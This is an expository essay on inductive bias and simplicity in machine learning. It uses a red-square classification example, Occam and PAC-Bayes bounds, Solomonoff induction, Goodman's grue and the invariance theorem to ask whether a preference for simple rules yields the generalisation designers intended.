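# Does a preference for simplicity lead learning systems to the intended generalisation?

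## What is an intended generalisation, and what counts as built-in structure?

Generalisation means going from examples to cases they do not cover. A child hears a limited number of sentences and then produces new ones. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, learns from one collection of photographs and then must sort photographs from elsewhere. In both cases many rules fit all the examples, so something other than the examples must determine which rule the learner applies to new cases. An old proposal, usually called Occam's razor, is that learners should favour simple rules. Researchers in linguistics, philosophy and machine learning disagree about whether this preference leads to the rule people intended, and so, more recently, do those studying whether AI systems will pursue the goals their designers intended.

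### The red square

Suppose every picture a learner sees in training shows either a red circle, labelled A, or a blue square, labelled B. The learner is then tested on a red square. The answer is A if the label follows colour and B if it follows shape, and nothing in the training pictures favours either answer.

The labelled pictures are the training data. A rule is a mathematical function that gives one label for every possible input, including inputs that never occurred in training. With two colours, two shapes and two labels, exactly four rules fit them.

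| Rule | Red circle | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A if red | A | B | A | B |
| A if circular | A | B | B | A |
| A only if both red and circular | A | B | B | B |
| A unless both blue and square | A | B | A | A |

This is called underdetermination, which means that several rules fit all the training data equally well but disagree on new cases. More data of the same kind would not help. A million more red circles and blue squares would rule out none of the four rules, whereas a single red square labelled B would rule out two. The toy case also understates the problem, because with two labels and n unseen inputs, 2ⁿ rules fit the training data.

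In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined a learner's inductive bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples, a definition Gordon and desJardins quote. Bias in this sense does not imply prejudice or error. Some biases are restrictions, which make certain rules unavailable. For example, a learner that sees only in black and white cannot represent the colour rule and has to use another one. Other biases are preferences, which leave every rule available but rank some above others.

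Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran a version of the red-square test on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the training images, colour, shape, size and orientation varied together, so each attribute predicted the label perfectly. In the test images, they no longer did. Across three quite different network designs and ten random starting points, the networks almost always answered according to colour. For two of the designs, accuracy on every other attribute was 33.3%, the same as guessing among three labels.

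### Intended by whom?

The intended generalisation is the rule that the people who set the task want applied to new cases, including cases unlike the training data. It depends on their purposes, so a paint manufacturer and a geometry teacher could supply the same pictures of red circles and blue squares but want different answers about a red square. The manufacturer would want it grouped with the red circles, and the teacher with the blue squares. Scimeca and colleagues used a formal version of this case, in which the training set belongs equally to a colour-naming task and a shape-naming task.

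*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) says that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and that a network cannot infer it from the training data. This is easy to overlook because people often share an intention without stating it. People classify solid objects by shape, as *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) notes, so the shape rule can look correct from the pictures alone. The intended rule is not always the one people use. In medicine, for example, designers may want a system to do better than human judgement. For complex problems, designers mostly cannot write the intended rule down, which is why they turn to learning from examples.

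A preference for simplicity is therefore neither right nor wrong about the red square until someone says what the labels are for.

### Success on familiar and unfamiliar cases

Test cases are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. The usual way to test a learning system is to split one collection at random, train on one part and test on the other. This measures only in-distribution success. It detects a learner that has merely memorised its examples, but if the collection contains only red circles and blue squares, all four rules in the table score 100%.

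Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the gap with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A small network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the objects moved. A rule like this, which works on the training distribution but fails where the intended rule would still work, is called a shortcut. Photographs allow similar shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them.

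### Four meanings of "simple"

A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards rules that are simple by some stated measure. Researchers use several measures.

A rule's description length is the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed language. If the language is a programming language, the length of the shortest program that produces an object is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model that minimises the bits needed to state the model plus the bits needed to state the data given the model. At most 2ᵏ rules can have a description of k bits or fewer, so few rules have short descriptions, and the theorems about simplicity rely on this fact.

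A rule is smooth if its output changes gradually as its input changes. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures smoothness by adding up every rise and fall in a network's output along a straight line from one training example to another. A low total means the function is smooth, that is, made up mainly of low frequencies.

Some researchers instead measure the size of the weights, usually as the sum of their squares. This matters because training can favour small weights even when the training objective doesn't reward them. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the clearest case, linear regression with at least as many input features as examples. Many solutions then fit the data exactly, and the standard training procedure, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error, provably arrives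 at the one with the smallest weights.

How easy a rule is to learn depends on both the rule and the learner. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract and use it. Colour is highly available because a network can recognise a red object from a single red pixel, whereas it must relate many pixels to each other to recognise a shape.

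These measures can disagree. The curve sin(1000x) has a very short formula, but it oscillates rapidly and contains a large weight. A gentle curve with irregular bumps is smooth, but may take pages to specify. Counting adjustable numbers is also unreliable, as Sterkenburg and colleagues show with the family of curves sin(αx). One number, α, fixes each curve, yet the family can reproduce any labelling of suitably chosen points, however many there are. Even a single measure can give different results depending on how the inputs are represented. The colour and shape rules are about equally short if the learner receives the words "red" and "square", but the colour rule is much shorter if it receives a grid of pixels.

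Simplicity bias is only one kind of inductive bias. Teney and colleagues found networks that differed in accuracy even though their functions were equally complex by the researchers' measure, so other inductive biases must have affected what the networks learned.

### A scale of built-in structure

Built-in structure means task-specific constraints present before learning on the task starts. It comes in degrees, and opponents in the debate often disagree about how much of it a given feature provides.

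A general-purpose network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, has little built-in structure because nothing in its wiring reflects the subject matter. It still has an inductive bias. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found strong biases in networks of this kind with random weights, before any training, even though such networks can represent practically any function with suitable weights.

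The training objective, the score that training tries to improve, adds a little more built-in structure. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that machine learning succeeded at language modelling, image generation and game-playing only after researchers recast each problem so that the data could supply graded, corrective feedback. Such an objective contains a human decision about what counts as an error, but no grammar or chess strategy. In the red-square case, a network that also had to redraw each picture would have to encode shape as well as colour, but this would not settle what the labels mean.

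Architecture can go further and encode a symmetry. In convolution, the standard example, a network applies the same small detector at every position in an image, so a pattern counts the same wherever it appears. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a convolutional network as a general-purpose network with most of its connections removed and the rest forced to share weights. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut with the stars and moons. Convolution does not help with the red square, because moving a picture sideways changes neither its colour nor its shape. Other architectures encode a tree, for instance by combining words into phrases and phrases into sentences.

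Innate knowledge of a domain is more specific still. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, describes a range of proposals about what is innate in human minds. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey propose a few broad concepts, such as object, agent, number and space. The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis propose a much longer list that includes tools, disease and kinship. Noam Chomsky's linguistics at one stage implied perhaps hundreds of innate grammatical principles and adjustable settings, but he later reduced those specific to language to perhaps one, an operation that joins structured expressions together.

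Preferences from earlier training are hard to place on this scale. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) reports experiments in which a network learned to name objects by shape and, for comparison, by colour. Shown the red square, a learner trained on shape would lean towards B, and one trained on colour would lean towards A. Each preference is learned if we consider the system's whole history, because it came from data. But it is present from the start of the new task and has the same effect there as an innate constraint.

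Every learner on the scale has some built-in structure. In the table above, two of the rules that fit assign the red square to A and two assign it to B, so a learner that gave all four equal standing would have no answer. More generally, averaged over all possible two-label problems, every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) discuss in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. As Buckner recounts, the philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that even the strictest behaviourists relied cheerfully on innate mechanisms, and Laurence and Margolis observe that if empiricism meant a mind without innate structure, there would be no empiricists.

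So "no built-in structure" can only mean none specific to the task. Buckner suggests judging a mechanism's specificity by the range of inputs that engage it. A reflex triggered only by flies is highly specific, and a memory that can store any experience is general. Many mechanisms fall in between, including convolution, which was invented for images. Goldblum and colleagues arranged tabular data, such as data on airline delays, into image-like grids. Convolutional networks still learned from them, though the tables had no spatial layout.

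### The two positions

Some researchers hold that a flexible learner with a general preference for simplicity will reach the intended generalisation if it has enough data. Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial, a curve that is a weighted sum of powers of x. He allows powers up to the fifteenth but penalises each power more heavily than the one below it. If the data lie on a line, the result is a line, and if they bend, the curve uses as many higher powers as it needs. In his comparison, this did as well as or better than both a rigid low-order curve and an unpenalised high-order one, whatever the amount of data. Goldblum and colleagues give a reason to expect such a preference to work across many subjects. Almost all conceivable datasets are patternless and impossible to compress, but real ones compress well, and neural networks also tend towards compressible patterns. One general design,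 the transformer, has meanwhile replaced specialised designs for vision and language.

A further, practical argument appears in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, which cites the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that general methods with more data and computation keep overtaking hand-coded knowledge. The paper adds that arguments based on the sparseness of children's experience are weak when applied to machines, which often have far more data. A defender of this camp can say that the red square is a puzzle only because the training data are so limited, and that a broad enough collection would include red squares.

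The other camp holds that reaching the intended rule requires task-specific structure. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) argues for innate structure in machines by analogy with animals, which are born with a good deal of it. He sees this as compatible with learning, since much of what he regards as innate consists of mechanisms for learning. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) cites convolution as evidence of how much one innate constraint can achieve, and argues that researchers draw an arbitrary line when they let designers fix the number of layers and the training objective but little else. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that scale will lead networks to the intended rule, because even very large datasets contain systematic coincidences that a network can exploit.

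Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, accept the case for generality within the training distribution but reject it elsewhere. Suppose the intended rule accepts any string of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and training covers every string of up to four digits. The rule accepts only two of these strings, 01 and 0011. A rule that lists those two strings can be shorter than one that compares the counts, so a learner that prefers short rules may settle on the list and reject 000111. In the paper's experiments, two networks learned to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One read the entire written computation, while the designers restricted the other to working on each subproblem in isolation. Both were almost perfect on computations of the lengths used in training. On computations 25% to 50% longer than the training limit, the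 unrestricted network got 24.5% right and the restricted one 99.3%.

Teney and colleagues take a position between the camps. They found that the simplicity bias of ordinary networks is close to ideal for classifying images but harmful on several other kinds of task, including many that use tabular data, where networks biased towards more complex functions did better. That counts against using a single bias for every task, but they used an automatic search to find a better bias for each dataset, without building in expert knowledge of the subject.

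The disagreement is partly about which kind of success is meant. Goldblum and colleagues expressly distinguish the problems their argument addresses from failures on out-of-distribution cases, while Yang and colleagues start from those failures. The red square is an out-of-distribution case, so a learner could meet every in-distribution guarantee in the literature and still label the square by colour when the learner's makers meant shape.

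## What do the theorems about simplicity guarantee?

A learner can label every training case correctly and still do badly on new ones, because it chose its rule after seeing the answers. Several theorems bound how much worse the rule can do on new cases than on the training cases. In the best known, the bound depends on the length of the rule's description.

### A bound for short rules

Suppose that the training and test cases all come independently from one source. The true error of a rule h is the probability that it mislabels a new case from that source. Its training error is the fraction of the m training cases that it mislabels. Suppose also that someone fixes a code before seeing any data, in which each rule h has a description of |h| bits. The code must be prefix-free, which means that no description is the beginning of another. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

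true error ≤ training error + √( (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

The first of the proof's two steps concerns a single rule picked before the data arrive. Each training case is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the rule's true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, the chance that the training error on m examples falls short of the true error by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). With 10,000 examples, the chance of a shortfall above about 0.012 is less than 5%.

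But a learner searches through many rules, and some of these will have done well on the training data by luck. The second step therefore covers all the rules at once using the union bound, which states that the chance that at least one rule misleads is at most the sum of the separate chances. The proof gives each rule h a share δ·2^(−|h|) of the permitted failure probability δ, so rules with longer descriptions get less. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives the square root above. The shares add up to at most δ because the code is prefix-free. A string of random bits from fair coin tosses begins with a given description of |h| bits with probability 2^(−|h|). It cannot begin with two different descriptions, so these probabilities sum to at most 1.

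For a rule of 1,000 bits and δ = 0.05, |h| ln 2 is about 693 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. The allowance is √(696/20,000), or about 0.19, with 10,000 examples and about 0.06 with 100,000. A rule of this length that mislabels 2% of the training cases therefore has a true error of at most 21% with 10,000 examples and 8% with 100,000. Nearly all of the allowance comes from choosing among rules, since the allowance for a rule picked in advance is only 0.012 with 10,000 examples.

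The guarantee is tighter for rules that fit the training data perfectly. A rule with a true error above ε labels all m independent cases correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The same weighted sum then limits the true error to (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, which for the 1,000-bit rule is 7% with 10,000 examples and 0.7% with 100,000. This argument goes back to Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth, who introduced what is now called Occam learning in 1987. An Occam learner must output a rule that agrees with the data and whose description grows more slowly than the number of examples. Blumer and his colleagues proved that any such learner predicts well on new cases from the same source. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt later proved the converse for many kinds of rule, showing that an Occam learner exists whenever good prediction is achievable.

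The proof does not assume that short rules are more likely to be true. Wilson states the bound for any prior P(h), a set of weights on rules that sum to at most 1, with ln(1/P(h)) in place of |h| ln 2. The weights must not depend on the data, but they can be quite wrong about which rules are plausible, and the bound is then loose. A bizarre rule given a short description in advance gets the same guarantee as a natural one. The bound is useful in the cases described in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), where the learner's bias matches the data well enough that a rule with high prior weight fits them. If no short rule fits, the bound still holds but gives no useful limit.

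### Solomonoff's predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that avoids choosing a single rule and averages over all programs instead. The data are a sequence of bits. At each step the predictor gives a probability for the next bit and then sees what the bit was. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), a string x has the prior probability

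M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits and the programs run on a fixed universal computer, one that can imitate any other. This is the chance that the computer, if fed random coin tosses as its program, prints something that begins with x. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). After 01 has appeared ten times in a row, a program that prints 01 forever contributes much more than one that prints the same twenty bits and then breaks the pattern, because the second program needs extra bits to specify the break.

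Suppose that the sequence really comes from a source μ, which gives each next bit some probability depending on the bits so far. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected squared difference between his predictor's probability and the true one, added up over all steps, is at most

(ln 2 / 2)·K(μ),

apart from a constant that depends on the computer. Here K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source. (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the total as K(μ) ln 2, because it counts the difference once for each of the two possible next bits.) For a source with a 1,000-bit program the limit is about 347. Since this covers infinitely many predictions, the differences must shrink towards zero. The expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is at most about 35,000, however long the sequence runs.

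Unlike the Occam bound, this result does not require independent cases. The source can have long-range patterns or change its behaviour partway through, as long as it is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that computability is still an inductive assumption. Treating this assumption as universal means holding that nature produces only computable sequences, a position he finds hard to evaluate.

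The predictor is not computable, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor can have the same guarantee. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so the sequence is computable, yet the predictor never learns to predict it.

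Sterkenburg also doubts that the proof depends on simplicity. The proof uses the fact that M(x) is at least w·μ(x) for every string x, where w is a fixed positive weight for the source μ. The predictor's total extra loss, measured in logarithms, is then at most ln(1/w). Any list of positive weights eventually gives convergence, whether or not it favours short programs. Simplicity does affect the speed, since a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)) makes the predictor learn sources with short programs quickly. But this is an advantage only if the sources people meet have short programs, which the theorem does not establish.

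### Networks that fit random labels

Classical statistical learning theory gives guarantees by limiting the capacity of the class of models a learner can choose from. Capacity is roughly the ability of the class to fit arbitrary labels. With two labels, the standard measure is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane can do this for three suitably placed points but never for four. If the capacity is finite, then with enough data the training error is close to the true error for every model in the class at once.

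In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that this could not explain the success of neural networks. They replaced the training labels in a standard image collection with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, though there was nothing to learn and they did badly on test images. With the real labels, the same networks fitted the training data and did well on new images. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the class of functions training can reach cannot be small either, because a small class could not have fitted the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual regularisers, such as a penalty on large weights, which trade some fit for a simpler model. The networks still generalised almost as well.

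When a model fits noisy labels perfectly, no theorem can show that the gap between its training error and its true error shrinks to zero as the training set grows. Suppose that a tenth of all labels, in training and in testing, are wrong at random. Even the best possible rule then has a true error of 10%. A model that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 10%, so the gap is at least 10% however large the training set. Yet some models that fit noisy training data perfectly still generalise well, which researchers call benign interpolation.

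Mikhail Belkin argued in a 2021 survey that successful learners select the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly. This would explain why larger networks often do better. A larger network can represent every function a smaller one can, so its smoothest perfect fit is at least as smooth. Belkin and colleagues had already found, for several types of learner, that as the class of functions available to the learner grows, test error first falls, then rises until the class is just big enough to fit all the data, and then falls again. This pattern is known as double descent.

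Wilson gives a similar answer in terms of description length, and argues that the behaviour is not unique to neural networks. He reproduces it by extending his penalised polynomial to the 150th power of x. The polynomial describes structured data reasonably well, but it can also pass through every point of pure noise.

The Occam bound can distinguish real labels from random ones, which a measure of capacity cannot do. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, has 50,000 training pictures. If their labels are chosen at random, each takes about 3.3 bits to record, so a rule that reproduces them all almost certainly needs a description of about 166,000 bits. The allowance in the formula is then greater than 1, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 1. A much shorter rule may fit the real labels, and the allowance would then be smaller.

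The network's description has to be much shorter than its raw weights. A million weights stored at 32 bits each take up 32 million bits, but an allowance of 0.2 with 50,000 examples requires a description of about 5,800 bits. Wilson's method is to train a network, measure its training error, compress it, and use the file size as an upper limit on its Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed exactly. He cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who used a more refined bound of this family to show, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights mislabels at most 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 images, compared with 90% for guessing.

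### Simple classes and simple models

In August 2026 Sterkenburg and colleagues objected that the explanations offered by Belkin, Wilson and others rely on the authority of the classical theorems without having a comparable theorem of their own. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a class of models, whereas these explanations concern properties of a single model, such as small weights, smoothness or a short description.

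The two kinds of simplicity do not always occur together. There are few short descriptions, so a class made up only of short rules is small and has low capacity. But a class of ten extremely complicated rules is also small, and the classical guarantee applies to it just as well. The guarantee depends on how few rules the learner had to choose from, regardless of how simple each one is. A learner with a low-capacity class will probably have a training error close to its true error whatever the source of the data, so the classical argument does not need to assume that the world is simple. If the class contains no good rule, both errors will be high and the learner's designers can see that it has failed.

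The newer explanations, as Sterkenburg and colleagues reconstruct them, have three steps. Researchers first find that training tends to produce some of the models that fit the training data perfectly rather than others. They then describe this tendency as a preference for simplicity. Finally, they assume that such a preference is good for generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports the last step, and they argue that researchers rely on the word "simplicity" instead. Calling the preference Occam's razor makes a substantial assumption about which models are good look like a familiar principle of method.

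Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that every learner needs an inductive bias that suits its task, as the no-free-lunch theorems show. A classical learner, too, needs a suitable class to achieve a low true error. But the newer accounts are still worse off in one respect, because their explanation of the gap between training and true error depends on the bias being a good one, while the classical guarantee about that gap holds whether or not the class is suitable.

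The Occam bound seems to be a counterexample because it gives a guarantee for each individual rule. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider this when they discuss PAC-Bayes bounds, which include Lotfi's result. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of a whole distribution of models, with a penalty that depends on how far the distribution is from a prior fixed in advance. If the distribution is concentrated on one model, the result is close to the Occam bound. They acknowledge that compression-based versions apply to individual models and give informative numbers for real networks. But these bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. The link to good generalisation therefore depends on an assumption about the learning problem, which Lotfi and colleagues make because real datasets contain a lot of structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues also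 note that Wilson's theorem is essentially a classical result about trading fit against complexity, with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity. They ask whether it then describes regularisation, which benign interpolation was supposed to lack.

This objection is stronger against the bounds as explanations of generalisation than as guarantees about a particular network. If the cases are independent and the code was fixed beforehand, an engineer can rely on the bound on a trained and compressed network's error without assuming that the world is simple. The bound does not explain why a compressible network fitted the data at all, or why training found it. Anyone who cites simplicity to explain why networks generalise on one task after another needs to explain both.

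Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to supply one, without endorsing any. The boldest is to claim that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that the principle has no ultimate justification, but argues that induction needs some such starting point. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general claim about the world hard to believe. The success of machine learning may be evidence for the claim, but then the claim cannot also explain that success.

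Another explanation is that the simplicity comes from the data. People decide what to measure, sort the results into categories and collect them in standard formats, which may create simple patterns for a learner to find, even if nobody intends to. This explanation fits curated image collections better than internet text, where people do little more than gather what others have written.

The third approach is to drop the general claim and look for suitable assumptions in each domain. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images have particular statistical properties, including correlations among many pixels at once and regularities that recur across scales, and that deep networks are well suited to exploiting them. This approach is the easiest of the three to test. It also departs furthest from the general claim, because the useful bias may differ from one domain to another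 and may not always count as simplicity. Teney and colleagues' results on tabular data suggest the same.

### A reply from the simplicity side

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland come closest to a reply in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026), though they respond to Sterkenburg's earlier chapter and to Goldblum and colleagues. They agree that past success cannot justify a bias, since expecting the next problem to resemble earlier ones is itself an inductive step. They also agree that the classical theory leaves a gap, and illustrate it with arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 18, where counting returns to 0 after 18. Suppose a function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both the obvious guess, f(x) = x, and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit these points, but the first takes 0 to 0 and the second takes 0 to 9. The two functions belong to different classes, each containing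 just 361 functions. The classical theory therefore protects a learner that uses either class from overfitting, which means doing much better on the training data than on new cases. It does not indicate which class contains a good rule, and they conclude that a theorem can prevent overfitting or underfitting, but not both.

One proposal gives Solomonoff's predictor access to all the information its user already has, called the user's information vantage point. The length of a program is then measured relative to that information. The main theorem compares this predictor with any rival on any sequence of data, with no assumption about where the data came from. The rival's advantage, measured by total logarithmic loss, is at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks, plus a constant. A rival with next year's share prices written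 into its code can therefore predict them much better. But a second theorem shows that no short program can create such information, so nobody can build such a rival from what they already know.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no realistic alternative to their predictor would be substantially better, though they say they cannot be sure it will be accurate. This is a good reason for someone with unlimited computing power to choose their predictor, but it does not explain why actual networks predict well. That would also require knowing that the data have patterns accessible from the vantage point and that networks come close to the ideal predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that networks do come close, but regard it as open whether the networks' bias extends to short programs in general. A further difficulty, raised in Sterkenburg's chapter, is that any computable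 method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor for some choice of universal computer and some limit on running time. Describing networks as approximations therefore adds little unless someone shows how close they come.

### Cases from a different source

Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error over a whole sequence, but not when the errors occur. So although it allows the source to change, it doesn't guarantee correct predictions when unfamiliar cases first appear. Suppose a long run of red circles and blue squares is followed by red squares labelled by shape. The predictor may get the first red squares wrong and still stay within its bound. It recovers because it receives the correct label after every prediction, whereas a classifier that finishes training before it is shown a red square gets no such correction.

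The Occam bound and the PAC-Bayes bounds assume that test cases come from the same source as the training cases, so they don't cover cases from a different source. "True error" means error on the training source. If that source produces only red circles and blue squares, the colour rule and the shape rule both have a true error of zero. Both rules can have short descriptions, and the bounds hold for both. If one rule is shorter, its bound is slightly tighter, but it still limits only mistakes about red circles and blue squares.

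The difficulty remains when the source produces a few red squares and the training sample happens to contain none. The 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples perfectly has a true error of at most 0.7%, so it could still get every red square wrong if they make up one case in a thousand. If the system is then used where half the cases are red squares, its error rate is 50%, which does not contradict the theorem. When two rules fit the training data equally well, these bounds don't show which is right in the new setting.

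## Simple according to which language?

The length of a description depends on the language, or code, in which it is written. Two codes can rank the same two rules in opposite orders, and the bounds in the previous section do not favour either code, because they hold for any code fixed before seeing the data. The advice to prefer the simplest rule therefore does not identify a rule until a language is chosen, and that choice may build in the structure that a preference for simplicity was supposed to make unnecessary.

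### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Every emerald examined so far is green, so people conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman introduces the word "grue", which depends on some future moment t. A thing is grue if it is green and has been examined before t, or if it is blue and has not been examined before t. No stone has to change colour to count as grue. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, so the same evidence fits the rule that all emeralds are grue. But this rule predicts that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

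The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words are basic. Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" requires mentioning t. But let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. People whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention t to define "green". So the mention of a time doesn't show that "grue" is the more complicated word. Rudolf Carnap's proposal that induction should use only purely qualitative properties, whose definitions mention no particular time or place, fails for the same reason.

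| Rule | In a green/blue language | In a grue/bleen language |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | Green | Grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen |
| All emeralds are grue | Green if examined before t, otherwise blue | Grue |

Each rule takes one word in one language and a longer phrase in the other. The definitions are symmetrical, so we can't tell from their form which language is right.

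Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used the words. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it, or words that apply to the same things, in many more past predictions. When two rules fit past observations equally well, Goodman chooses the one with the better entrenched words. This describes what people do, but gives no reason to expect that future emeralds will fit the chosen rule. A newly built learner also has no history of predictions, so its designers would have to supply their own.

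In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", W. V. Quine argued that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that green emeralds are more alike by this standard than grue ones. Natural selection explains why the standard works as well as it does, since creatures that generalised badly tended to die before they could reproduce. In effect, Quine accepted that the language is built in. But creatures that grouped things by grue, with t set to next year, would have survived just as well until now. Quine did not think this mattered, because he saw no way to justify induction from outside science and was content to use Darwin's theory to explain it. He also thought that innate similarity was only a starting point, and that science develops better groupings over time. Colour, for example, is prominent in our inborn sense of similarity but has little importance in physics.

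Norton (2004) challenges the symmetry itself in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*. Ordinarily, he argues, there are facts that distinguish green from grue, and an account of induction can use them. For example, the colour of an emerald depends on its chemistry, and chemists know of no process that depends on when someone first looks at a stone. A defender of grue could restore the symmetry by rewriting chemistry, and eventually all of science, in grue-like terms. But then the two descriptions may be different notations for the same facts, in which case there is no need to choose between them. This is a good reply for scientists, who have a great deal of background knowledge, but it is less help to a learner that has only a list of examined emeralds.

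### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity seems to offer a way out, because it uses languages that can express any computable pattern. Let K_A(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x in language A, and K_B(x) the same for language B. If both languages are universal, which means that each can imitate any other, then there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

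The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in A that reads and runs programs written in B. If the interpreter is 5,000 bits long, putting it in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) + 5,000. An interpreter written in B for A programs gives the same kind of bound with A and B swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter's length depends on x, so the same c works for all objects.

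For long sequences the constant becomes negligible. If c is 5,000 bits, the two complexities of a million-bit sequence differ by at most 0.005 bits per symbol. But Sterkenburg points out that this depends on fixing the two languages first and then letting the sequence grow. If the sequence is fixed first, someone can choose two universal languages in which its complexities differ by any amount.

The red square example shows how this affects the choice of a rule. Suppose that in some universal language A, the shortest program for the colour rule is 20 bits long and the shortest for the shape rule is 60 bits. We can define another language B in which the single digit 0 is a complete program that produces the shape rule. Every other program in B is the digit 1 followed by a program in A, which runs as usual.

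| Rule | Shortest program in A | Shortest program in B |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 20 bits | 21 bits |
| Shape | 60 bits | 1 bit |

B is universal because it can run every A program with one extra bit. A rule's complexity in A never differs from its complexity in B by more than 59 bits, as the theorem requires. Yet a learner that prefers short programs will label the red square by colour if it uses A and by shape if it uses B. If the learner gives each rule a weight of 2^(−length), the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of colour under A and about a million to one in favour of shape under B.

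More data can overcome the difference, but only if they distinguish the two rules. Suppose that listing each exception to a rule takes ten bits. A learner using B then needs only three red squares labelled by colour before the colour rule, at 21 bits, becomes shorter than the shape rule with its exceptions, at 31. Both rules fit red circles and blue squares, so if the learner saw only more of these, the choice would still depend entirely on the language. Similarly, emeralds examined before t fit both "green" and "grue", so they cannot offset the advantage grue has in a language that describes it more briefly.

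### Is the language built-in structure?

The simplicity of a language depends on the language used to describe it, so insisting on the simplest universal language is not enough to rule out language B, even though B looks contrived. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for a most natural universal machine, but thinks they would look much like arguments for a particular inductive bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about networks with small weights. Whether a function has small weights depends on how the weights represent it, so anyone who explains generalisation by small weights must also explain why that representation is a good one.

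If no language is specified, any learner can count as preferring short descriptions. Suppose a learner gives each rule some prior probability P. By a standard result in coding theory, there is a code that describes each rule in about log₂(1/P) bits, so the rules the learner favours have short descriptions. Even a learner that confidently expects emeralds to be grue therefore prefers simple rules, as measured in its own code.

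Every choice of language is thus an inductive bias, but not every language has structure built in for a specific task. Language B does, because its definition includes the whole shape rule, which moves about 60 bits from the program into the language. An ordinary programming language chosen without coloured shapes in mind contains no rule for them, although it still ranks one rule above the other. The constant in the invariance theorem limits how much a designer can hide this way, because an interpreter for B written in A must contain whatever B adds.

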